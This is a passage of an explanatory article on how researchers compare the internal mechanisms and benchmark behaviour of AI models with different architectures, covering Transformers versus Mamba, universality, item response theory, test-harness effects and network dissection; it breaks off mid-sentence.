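# Comparing the internal mechanisms of AI models that share no common parts

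## Why two AI models may have no parts in common

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks for the causes of their outputs. Researchers usually study one model at a time, most often a Transformer, the standard design for large language models. Comparing models matters in practice because a finding about today's model is more useful if it also holds for the next. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked how far findings carry over when the design changes. Such comparisons are difficult because most findings are about particular parts of one model, and another model may lack those parts.

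### Layers, neurons, features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Its activations at a given internal point are the numbers it computes there for a given input. Pythia-160M, a small open Transformer, has 12 layers and carries 768 numbers per token from one layer to the next. Its activations after layer 6 for the last word of "the tiger punched the panther" are a list of 768 numbers. A representation is the pattern these lists form across a set of inputs, in which the lists for some sentences are close together and others are far apart.

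A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. Early work on image models found neurons that seemed to respond to one visual property each, such as a vertical edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many neurons in larger models respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers now suspect that models hold features "in superposition", as nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations, which would let a layer hold more features than it has neurons. On this view, a feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. For example, in a layer of two neurons, the feature for past tense might be both activations rising together, while a rise in either one alone would mean little.

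People also use "feature" for the property itself. Williams and colleagues separate the two uses with a distinction from philosophy, calling the internal pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. The distinction matters for comparing models because two models can have the same content in vehicles that look nothing alike.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes circuits as features joined by weights, often with fewer than a dozen features. One much-studied example, the induction circuit, helps a model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. One head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The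 other finds an earlier token marked "Harry", in this case "Potter", and copies it.

Reading activations can show that a model carries some information, but the model's output may never use it. One way to test whether it does is ablation, which removes a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) ablated "Agent neurons", which respond selectively to whoever performs the action in a sentence. Small models relied on these neurons to answer questions about semantic roles, while in large models the neurons interfered with answering them.

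Activation swapping runs a model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. Wang and colleagues did this to a model of the Mamba design on the induction task. They took activations from a run in which a different word followed the first occurrence of a repeated word, such as "Harry", and put them into the normal run one layer at a time. The swap at layer 17 lowered the right answer's score the most. Steering instead adds a chosen quantity to the model's activations. For example, an experimenter might average a model's activations over cheerful reviews, subtract the average over gloomy ones, and add the difference while the model writes a new review.

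### A Transformer block beside a Mamba block

A Transformer block does two jobs in turn. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a bank of neurons, processes each token on its own. Write $r_i$ for the list of numbers that the model carries for token $i$. With one head, and leaving out normalisation, the block computes

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + W_o\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j, \qquad\text{then}\qquad r_i \leftarrow r_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 r_i).$$

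The head assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to each token $j$ up to and including the current token $i$, then takes the weighted average of their values $v_j$. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 r_i)$ is one MLP neuron.

Mamba is a design that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed in order to make long texts cheaper to process. Its block has no attention heads and no separate MLP. Slightly simplified from Wang and colleagues, it computes

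$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(x_i, x_{i-1},\dots)), \qquad h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i), \qquad r_i \leftarrow r_i + W_o(s_i\circ g_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a projection of $r_i$, SiLU is a smooth on-off function, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The local convolution blends $x_i$ with the $x$ values of the few tokens just before it. The running state $h_i$ is the old state, scaled down by an amount that depends on the current input, plus a new contribution. The block then reads $s_i$ out of the state, multiplies it by a gate $g_i$ that depends only on the current token, and adds the result to $r_i$.

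Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the state update reduces to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t,$$

where $g_t$, between 0 and 1, is a different gate, one that controls what enters the state. Suppose the state is 2 and the new input is 10. With $g_t = 0.1$ the state becomes 2.8, and the model has nearly ignored the input. With $g_t = 0.9$ it becomes 9.2, and the model has nearly forgotten its past.

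A Transformer keeps an entry for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, while Mamba compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. An experimenter can change what a Transformer has stored about the fifth word by editing that word's entry. In Mamba, information about the fifth word is mixed with information about all the other words, so there is no separate entry to edit.

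| Job | Transformer | Mamba | Do the parts correspond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry information between blocks | Running list $r_i$, to which each block adds | The same | Yes |
| Bring in distant tokens | Attention heads over stored entries | Running state of fixed size | In purpose only |
| Bring in the nearest tokens | No dedicated part; a head can learn to do it | Local convolution | No |
| Process one token alone | MLP neurons | Projections and gate inside the same block | Hardly |

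Layers with the same number do not correspond either. With width $D$, a Transformer's attention-plus-MLP pair has about $12D^2$ parameters and a Mamba block has about $6D^2$, so Gu and Dao stack two Mamba blocks for each pair. The Mamba model that Wang and colleagues compare with Pythia-160M therefore has 24 layers, while Pythia has 12. They write that MLP neurons have "hardly a counterpart" in Mamba, and they found almost no similarity when they matched neurons across the two models anyway.

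A mathematical link between the designs does exist. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, restate an earlier result that lets one write a state-space layer's outputs, for all tokens at once, as

$$Y = (L\circ CB^{\top})X.$$

In this form, $C$ corresponds to attention's queries, $B$ to its keys and $X$ to its values, while $L$ is a mask that gives older tokens less weight, so one can compute something like an attention pattern for Mamba. The correspondence is weaker than it looks, because the equation shows that the two calculations match in form but not whether the trained models have learned the same things. Standard attention also applies a softmax to its scores, making them positive and sum to one, and the formula has no such step.

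An architecture's parts also change from version to version. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can do without the short convolution, so they removed it. They also alternate its state-space blocks with MLP blocks, which means a transformer's MLP neurons again have a counterpart. Developers including NVIDIA and Tencent now build hybrids that mix attention with Mamba-style layers. Researchers who define a comparison by current parts may soon have to redefine it.

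### Three kinds of measure

Even language models with no parts in common all take in text and output probabilities for tokens. Anyone with access to their weights can also change an activation partway through the computation and see how the output changes. But if two models split text into tokens differently, their probabilities cover different lists of tokens. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models with the same tokenizer. Those models also had the same training data.

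Methods of comparing models differ in where their measures come from. An external measure is a test, label set or algorithm defined independently of the models being compared and applied to all of them in the same way. An architecture-native measure refers to parts of a particular design, such as attention heads. A pairwise measure is derived from the two models together, for example from how each arranges the same inputs or from a trained translation between them.

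*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared four Transformers, BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, with human raters. The study used 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", each with a passive version that kept the meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that reversed the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the original's activations were closer to those of the reversed sentence, which has the same grammar but the opposite meaning. Human raters judged the passive version to be closer to the original.

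The information might still be in a small part of the activations, so Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same roles, and tested them on sentence structures they had not seen. Accuracy mostly stayed below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Both procedures need only a list of numbers for each sentence, so they can be used on Mamba as well as on Transformers.

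A different external test can give a different impression. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four Transformers, froze their layers, and fitted a simple readout to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?". The readout scored between 36 and 45 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, compared with 24 to 26 for untrained models. Part of the gain may come from the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, which they allowed to adapt. Their sentences were also easier in one respect than those of Denning and colleagues, who chose events in which either party could plausibly be the doer because plausibility often reveals the roles in ordinary text. An external measure treats all models alike, but the conclusion depends on which measure researchers choose.

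Interventions can make such a test more demanding. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes edits to a language model's encoding of two-clause sentences. The experimenters distinguished six roles, with a subject, a verb and an object for each clause, and each edit replaced one subject or object inside the encoding. If a model tracks roles, replacing the object should change who was acted upon without changing who acted.

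Denning and colleagues also examined attention heads, which are parts of the architecture itself. In BERT they found several that separated same-role from reversed-role pairs well, the best with an accuracy of 0.79. In that head, the verb gave more attention to the doer than to the one acted upon, across most sentence structures. This finding is far more specific than anything the classifiers had found in the activations, but it applies only to BERT. The analysis needed attention from earlier words to later ones, and heads in the other three models attend only to earlier words. The measure therefore did not carry over even from one Transformer to another, and it cannot be applied to Mamba, which has no attention heads.

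A pairwise measure would give both models the same sentences, list which sentences lie close together in each, and compare the lists. It would not require a definition of an agent, which makes it attractive but is also a weakness for this question. All four models that Denning and colleagues tested grouped sentences largely by grammar, so two of them could agree closely on the arrangement while both did poorly at tracking who saved whom.

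### The universality hypothesis

Researchers disagree about how much agreement such comparisons should find. *Zoom In* states the optimistic view, known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The hypothesis covers several claims, which Wang and colleagues separate according to whether the models differ in training run, size, architecture, or the language or medium of their data. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

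If the hypothesis is false, according to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), there is little hope of finding patterns that hold across training runs, architectures and datasets, and each model may need to be explained from scratch. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similar representations across random initializations, widths, architectures, training objectives and even vision and language. It adds that mechanisms shared by many systems should depend only on what those systems have in common, so they should be simpler to describe than any single model.

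Recent work has mostly narrowed the claim that two models may have no parts in common. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares training runs of one architecture that differ only in their random start. The runs learn matching features, but the features line up only after one rotates all the axes of one model's activation space together. Two models with the same architecture can therefore still lack common parts, in that the fifth number in one model's activations need not mean the same thing as the fifth number in the other's. Attention heads have a similar problem. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's index within its layer is arbitrary.

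*What, Where, and How* (2026) divides the hypothesis differently. It compares two code models across two languages. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over the layers. Because the comparison covers only two models, it doesn't show whether architecture, data or the random start caused the differences. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers both brains and networks, accepts that shared representations exist but cites systematic differences between perceptual systems as evidence against the strong form of the claim.

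### Multiple realizability

A version of this problem appears in philosophy as the multiple realizability thesis, which holds that many different physical structures can carry out the same function. Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1967, with pain as the main example. Mammals, birds and perhaps octopuses all feel pain, but their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain is unlikely to be identical with any one physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry distinguishes realizability, which means that different structures could carry out a function, from realization, which means that they actually do. It is easy to establish that two AI models could carry out the same function with different structures, but whether they do has to be checked case by case.

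A very small network shows why performance cannot determine whether two models have parts in common. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) notes that a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output can compute AND, OR or XOR ("one or the other but not both"), depending only on its weights, so equal structure does not guarantee equal function. The same network can also compute XOR in more than one way. In version A, one hidden unit detects "at least one input is on", the other detects "both are on", and the output subtracts the second from the first. In version B, one hidden unit detects "only the left input", the other detects "only the right input", and the output adds them.

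| Inputs (left, right) | XOR, as A and B both give it | A without its "both" unit | B without its "only right" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B both give the correct output on all four possible inputs, so no test on those inputs can distinguish them. But if we ablate one unit in each, they fail on different inputs.

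*Measuring Neural Network Similarity* also borrows terms from biology for such cases. Homologous structures descend from a common ancestor, as the image models ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 descend from one blueprint. Convergent structures reach the same function from separate origins. The article's example is convolutional networks and vision Transformers, which both classify images. The article calls the analogy conceptual, since networks do not inherit anything as animals do. Mamba would also be awkward to classify, because Gu and Dao made its block by merging a Transformer-style MLP with an earlier design inspired by a form of attention.

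David Lewis replied to Putnam that identity claims hold within a domain, so pain may be one thing in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim built on this with "local reductions", one for each type of structure. Temperature, the usual scientific precedent, is the average kinetic energy of molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma. This view suits AI models rather well, since a finding about attention heads is also local. It can completely explain how Transformers do something without explaining anything about Mamba.

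The internals still matter under multiple realizability, though people have often concluded otherwise. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues against that conclusion using chess as an example. People can play chess with wooden pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But an observer who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing that the front-row pieces all have the same size and shape. Researchers who study a neural network are in the observer's position, because nobody has given them the rules.

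How different two mechanisms are also depends on how closely one looks. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the true one, and that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. They also warn against dismissing behaviour as evidence. A score alone reveals little about mechanism, but odd answers in edge cases and characteristic patterns of failure can favour one algorithm over another before anyone has examined the model's internals.

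## Comparing what models can do with shared tests

Accuracy is the simplest external measure. An evaluator gives every model the same questions and reports the share each one answers correctly. The same test works for a Transformer, a Mamba model or a commercial model whose weights are private. But two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. According to *AI Measurement Science*, a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds, where it fails or how far its abilities extend beyond the test.

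### From accuracy to item response theory

Accuracy also counts every question equally, however easy or hard it is. Educational testers met this problem when they had to compare students who had taken different exams, and they developed item response theory (IRT) to solve it. IRT uses the record of who answered what to estimate two things together: the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question, or item. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is

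$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is the item's slope, or discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope controls how fast that chance rises as ability passes that point.

Suppose two models answer three items, and the evaluator already knows the items' parameters from other models' answers.

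| Item | Difficulty $b$ | Slope $a$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | wrong | right |

Both models have an accuracy of two thirds. To estimate a model's ability, the evaluator looks for the $\theta_m$ that makes its actual answers most probable. With $x_{mi}$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that value satisfies

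$$\sum_i a_i x_{mi} = \sum_i a_i P_{mi}.$$

For model A, the left side is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An ability of 0.5 gives probabilities of 68%, 62% and 27% on the three items, which makes the right side 1.5 as well. For model B, the left side is 1 + 2 = 3, and the matching ability is about 1.9. B's estimated ability is higher because it solved the item with the steepest slope. Its one mistake was on an item that barely separates strong models from weak ones. At its estimated ability, B had an 81% chance of getting that item right, so IRT attributes the mistake to chance.

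Three items are far too few to trust this gap, because the standard errors, about 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, are nearly as large as the gap. An item adds $a_i^2P_{mi}(1-P_{mi})$ to the precision of an estimate, so item 3 adds 1 for a model of ability 1 but only 0.07 for a model of ability 3. A test that all the strong models pass easily therefore does little to rank them. Psychometricians plot an item's contribution at each ability level as an item information curve, an idea that also appears in *A benchmark is a sensor*.

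### Many benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

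where $C_m$ is the model's ECI, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. So ARC-AGI looks like the harder test to the weaker model's developers and the easier one to the stronger model's.

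The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values define the scale for every other model. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index, because scores near 0 or 1 carry little information. Epoch now fits the index with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each model. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%.

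A single overall score can hide variation between fields. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and sets a record of 170 on mathematics, but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. (Epoch refits all the scores together as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it.) On a rival index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but Astra is ahead on building 3D scenes and on robotics. Epoch also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

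A high score across many benchmarks may not carry over to other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

One response is to score each model on several abilities instead of one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with a multidimensional version of IRT, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models when some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for the models. The same problem could arise between two AI models with very different designs.

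In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a task can make, such as how much quantitative reasoning it needs, and automated the rating of each question against each rubric. They applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models. A model's results show how demanding a task can get on each scale before the model starts to fail. In IRT, an item's difficulty depends on how models answered it, whereas a demand rating comes from the question itself. The ratings can therefore help explain a failure and predict results on questions that no model has tried.

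### How the set-up can favour one model

Even when all models get the same questions, the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test, may favour one of them. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts AI agents into interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. A model has to work out both over many moves, so its performance depends heavily on what the harness lets it keep from earlier moves.

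In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI used two settings of its own programming interface. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, so which model was ahead depended on the settings. François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, replied that it is fair to use general-purpose settings open to all users, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

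The gap persisted with newer models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which by then let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. That title overstates the harness's role, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter for its provider, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Posts that month by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz give 70.3% for the same model and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, both on the standard set-up.

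Fable is therefore ahead when both models use the standard harness, but Astra's best score is higher than Fable's. Neither result settles which model is better at these puzzles, because the 100% and the 79% come from different set-ups and the standard harness may lack something that Astra relies on. An external measure requires applying a test to all models in the same way, but this does not guarantee that the test suits them all equally well.

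A controlled experiment can at least measure how much of a result comes from the set-up. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing commands in Bash, a language for controlling computers. One of the 56 tasks was to create a file containing an exact string of text with many quotation marks, dollar signs and other symbols that Bash treats as instructions. Normally the computer runs the command as the model wrote it. On the "nested" path, software first puts the command inside double quotes for a second program to interpret, as can happen when an agent works on a remote machine. A quotation mark in the command may then end the quoted text too early.

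Li and colleagues saved each model's replies and ran the same replies down both paths. They also told the models about the extra step, collected new replies, and ran those down both paths too. GPT-5.6 Sol had these success rates:

| | Command runs directly | Command takes the nested path |
|---|---|---|
| Model not told of the extra step | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Model told of the extra step | 55.4% | 91.1% |

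The nested path lowered the model's score by 64.3 points, but the model recovered 60.7 of them by writing its commands differently. An ordinary evaluation would show only the drop from 94.6% to 91.1%, which suggests that the path hardly matters. Across eight model configurations, the path lowered scores by 55.4 to 73.2 points. Six configurations recovered at least 30.4 points when they had information about the path, and the other two recovered none. The strongest models were almost equally good at writing direct commands, so a test of direct commands alone would have missed the main difference between them.

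The ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot be broken down this way because changing the harness also changes the model's moves. Li and colleagues could separate the harness from the model's response to it in QuoteBench because each task needs only one reply, which they could hold fixed.

### Where two models make mistakes

Evaluators can get more out of the same test by comparing mistakes question by question. Imagine two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about 10 questions and would agree on being right or wrong 82% of the time. Suppose they are in fact both wrong on 60 questions, which raises their agreement to 92%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

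$$\kappa = \frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.56,$$

on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

Shared mistakes are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some questions are hard for everyone and answer keys can be wrong. If the key is wrong on 60 questions, two excellent models will both be marked wrong on all 60. With item response theory (IRT), an evaluator can use each question's difficulty to estimate how often both models should miss it, then look for shared mistakes beyond that baseline. If both models give the same wrong answer, that is also stronger evidence than the fact that both were wrong.

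This approach depends on someone having written the right questions. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, instead searched ordinary text for places where one language model predicts the next word better than another. They took about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For each word $w$ they built the list

$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}),$$

in which $e_w$ is a set of 768 numbers describing the word and its context, and $p_{w,1}$ and $p_{w,2}$ are the probabilities that the two models gave it. The description comes from a third model, Longformer, so the method needs no access to the activations of the models it compares. It also copes with different tokenizers, since Tjuatja and Neubig multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get one probability for the whole word.

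They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary had 3,000 features, with an average of 50 active per word. The two probabilities might have had little effect on the SAE among 768 other numbers, so they gave the probabilities more weight, until these made up 70% of the input's size. They kept the features on which the models differed clearly and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe what the words in each had in common. One feature, for example, covered "were" after "if you". The result is a pairwise measure of behaviour because the dictionary depends on both models' probabilities.

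Tjuatja and Neubig compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of Transformers. They also measured perplexity, a summary of how badly a model predicts a whole body of text, where lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter models from the two families had almost the same perplexity, 9.86 and 9.80, yet comparisons between the families found the most features that distinguished the models. For example, Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo at semicolons and other whitespace. Llama's chat version had a much worse perplexity than its base model, 13.9 against 9.9, but it predicted better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

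Some of these differences also appear in text the models generate. Tjuatja and Neubig had the 13-billion-parameter models generate text freely and tested eight predictions about which would use a given string more often. Statistical tests supported six. BehaviorBox is better at finding differences to investigate than at explaining them. For example, it is hard to infer a mechanism from a tendency to use tabs. The two families may have been trained on differently formatted books, or the difference may come partly from how they split whitespace into tokens. Tjuatja and Neubig also acknowledge that combining token probabilities can add noise when tokenizers differ.

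### Two mechanisms behind one perfect score

Trained models can reach a perfect score by different means, as the two XOR networks did. The "Clock" and "Pizza" solutions to modular addition are a famous but disputed example. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) give a clearer one in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained small Transformers to take a list of 16 different whole numbers in random order and write them out from smallest to largest. The models had two layers with one attention head each, although a single layer can do the task, and received no information about each number's position in the list.

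Gatmiry and colleagues trained every model on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All the models learned to sort 16 numbers with perfect accuracy. When the second attention layer was removed, some models still sorted perfectly, but accuracy fell to around zero in almost all the others. Removing the first attention layer broke every model. Gatmiry and colleagues call models that don't need the second layer single-stage, and those that need it two-stage.

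On lists longer than 16, two-stage models sorted almost perfectly and single-stage models failed. The explanation lies in the gaps between numbers. A model that has just written 40 must find the next larger number in the list, which is harder when several candidates are close together. For $K$ numbers from a range of 1 to $N$, the average gap is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With $N=256$, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 numbers and 2 in a list of 128, so longer lists have many small gaps, which were rare in training.

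Single-stage models handle crowded numbers badly. At the training length, their working head gives noticeable attention to about 3.6 numbers at a time, and later parts of the network probably choose among them. At eight times that length, the figure is 8.7. In two-stage models, the first head attends to about 1.5 numbers at the training length and 3.1 at eight times that length.

The two heads in a two-stage model also do different jobs. Gatmiry and colleagues forced one head at a time to attend to a number they chose and counted how often the model then wrote that number. Redirecting the second head worked almost every time, whatever the gap between the current number and the next. Redirecting the first head, with its input to the second left unchanged, sometimes worked when the gap was 1 and almost never when it was 20. So the first head influences the answer directly only when the next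 number is close. It also seems to provide an upper limit for the second head. When the researchers moved the first head's attention to a larger number, the second head usually attended to a number between the current one and that larger one.

Very small differences in the initial weights determine which mechanism a model learns. When the weights in both layers started with a typical size of 0.01, 26% of models became two-stage. That share rose to 100% when the second layer's typical size was raised to 0.013, and fell to 0% when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead.

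### When behaviour reveals the mechanism

Both kinds of sorting model score perfectly on random lists of 16 numbers, but they perform differently on a shuffled list of the numbers from 101 to 116, where every gap between neighbours in sorted order is 1. Two-stage models sort such lists and single-stage models fail, even though the lists are no longer than those they trained on. An evaluator could use this test without access to the models' internals, but would have to know to try it. A random draw almost never produces 16 consecutive numbers, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the models' perfect scores that gaps matter.

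The test also stops working if training changes. Gatmiry and colleagues trained more models on lists of other lengths. With 32 numbers, single-stage models got 89% of positions right on a fully consecutive list. With 64, where small gaps are common in training, they got every position right, as two-stage models did, so passing the test at that length doesn't show which mechanism a model has.

A link between behaviour and mechanism may not carry over to a related task either. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, which is only the first step of sorting. Again some models needed the second attention layer and others did not, but unlike in sorting, the single-stage models did better on longer lists. Two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. Single-stage models were worse with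 repeated numbers. On a third task, making change greedily with a given set of coins, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on larger sets, as in sorting, but the models overall did not fall into two clear groups.

Differences in behaviour are still firmer evidence than agreement. If two models give different outputs for the same input under the same set-up, they compute different functions, so something in their workings must differ, though the difference may be minor. Among the two-stage sorters, most could handle gaps of 1 without the second attention layer and a minority could not, so models with the same label and the same scores still divided the computation differently between their layers. To trace a difference in outputs to a particular mechanism, a researcher needs rival accounts of how the models work and an input on which those accounts predict different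 answers.

What a failure means also depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads instead of one, all the models in their main comparison were single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists. Failure on long lists therefore indicates a single-stage mechanism only in models with one head per layer. A Transformer and a Mamba model have different architectures, so researchers comparing them would have to establish separately what a given failure means in each.

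## Measuring internals against human labels, human judgements and brain data

Researchers can also examine each model's internals using categories that come from outside the model. They might count the units in each network that respond to lamps, or measure how closely each network's activations match people's judgements of what looks alike. These measures are still external, but researchers need access to the activations and must choose which ones to use.

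### Counting concept detectors

Network dissection is an early method of this kind for image models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed it for convolutional networks, whose units each produce a map of how strongly they respond at each place in an image. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for about 1,200 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. Most labels apply to particular pixels. For each unit $k$, the procedure is as follows:

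1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare that region with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for every concept $c$.

The comparison uses intersection over union, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

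If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 300 pixels are in both, the union is 1,500 pixels and the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and label it with the highest-scoring concept. A layer's total is the number of different concepts detected, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the total.

The cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the totals but not the ranking of the networks. Very common concepts have more difficulty reaching the cut-off. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour labels, and a unit's regions cover only about 0.5% of the total area. A colour that fills more than 12.5% of the area therefore can't score above the cut-off of 0.04, even if the unit responds to nothing else.

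In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most detected concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. A longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), added DenseNet, which came second, but VGG had the most concepts per unit. The width of a layer matters. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, with some other changes, they found many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy.

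They also rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, although the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same outputs. Dissection therefore measures how well human concepts line up with single units, and two networks that hold the same information could have very different numbers of detected concepts.

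Researchers still use the method, but it is harder to apply to newer architectures. A vision Transformer has a list of activations for each image patch and no ready-made map. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) therefore put the patches' activations back into a grid. They then redrew the labelled images at random many times and relabelled the units each time. On average, a unit's most frequent label came up in 91.3% of draws for the Transformer ViT-B/16, 79.2% for ResNet-50 and only 27.8% for ConvNeXt, even though ConvNeXt is convolutional. With CLIP-Dissect, which uses a separate image-and-text model to choose labels, ResNet-50 was the most stable of the three and ViT-B/16 the least. Comparing detectors across these networks would therefore depend on labels of very uneven reliability.

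### Reading labels with a probe

A concept may also be spread over many units. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a labelled property from a layer's activations while the model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind computes

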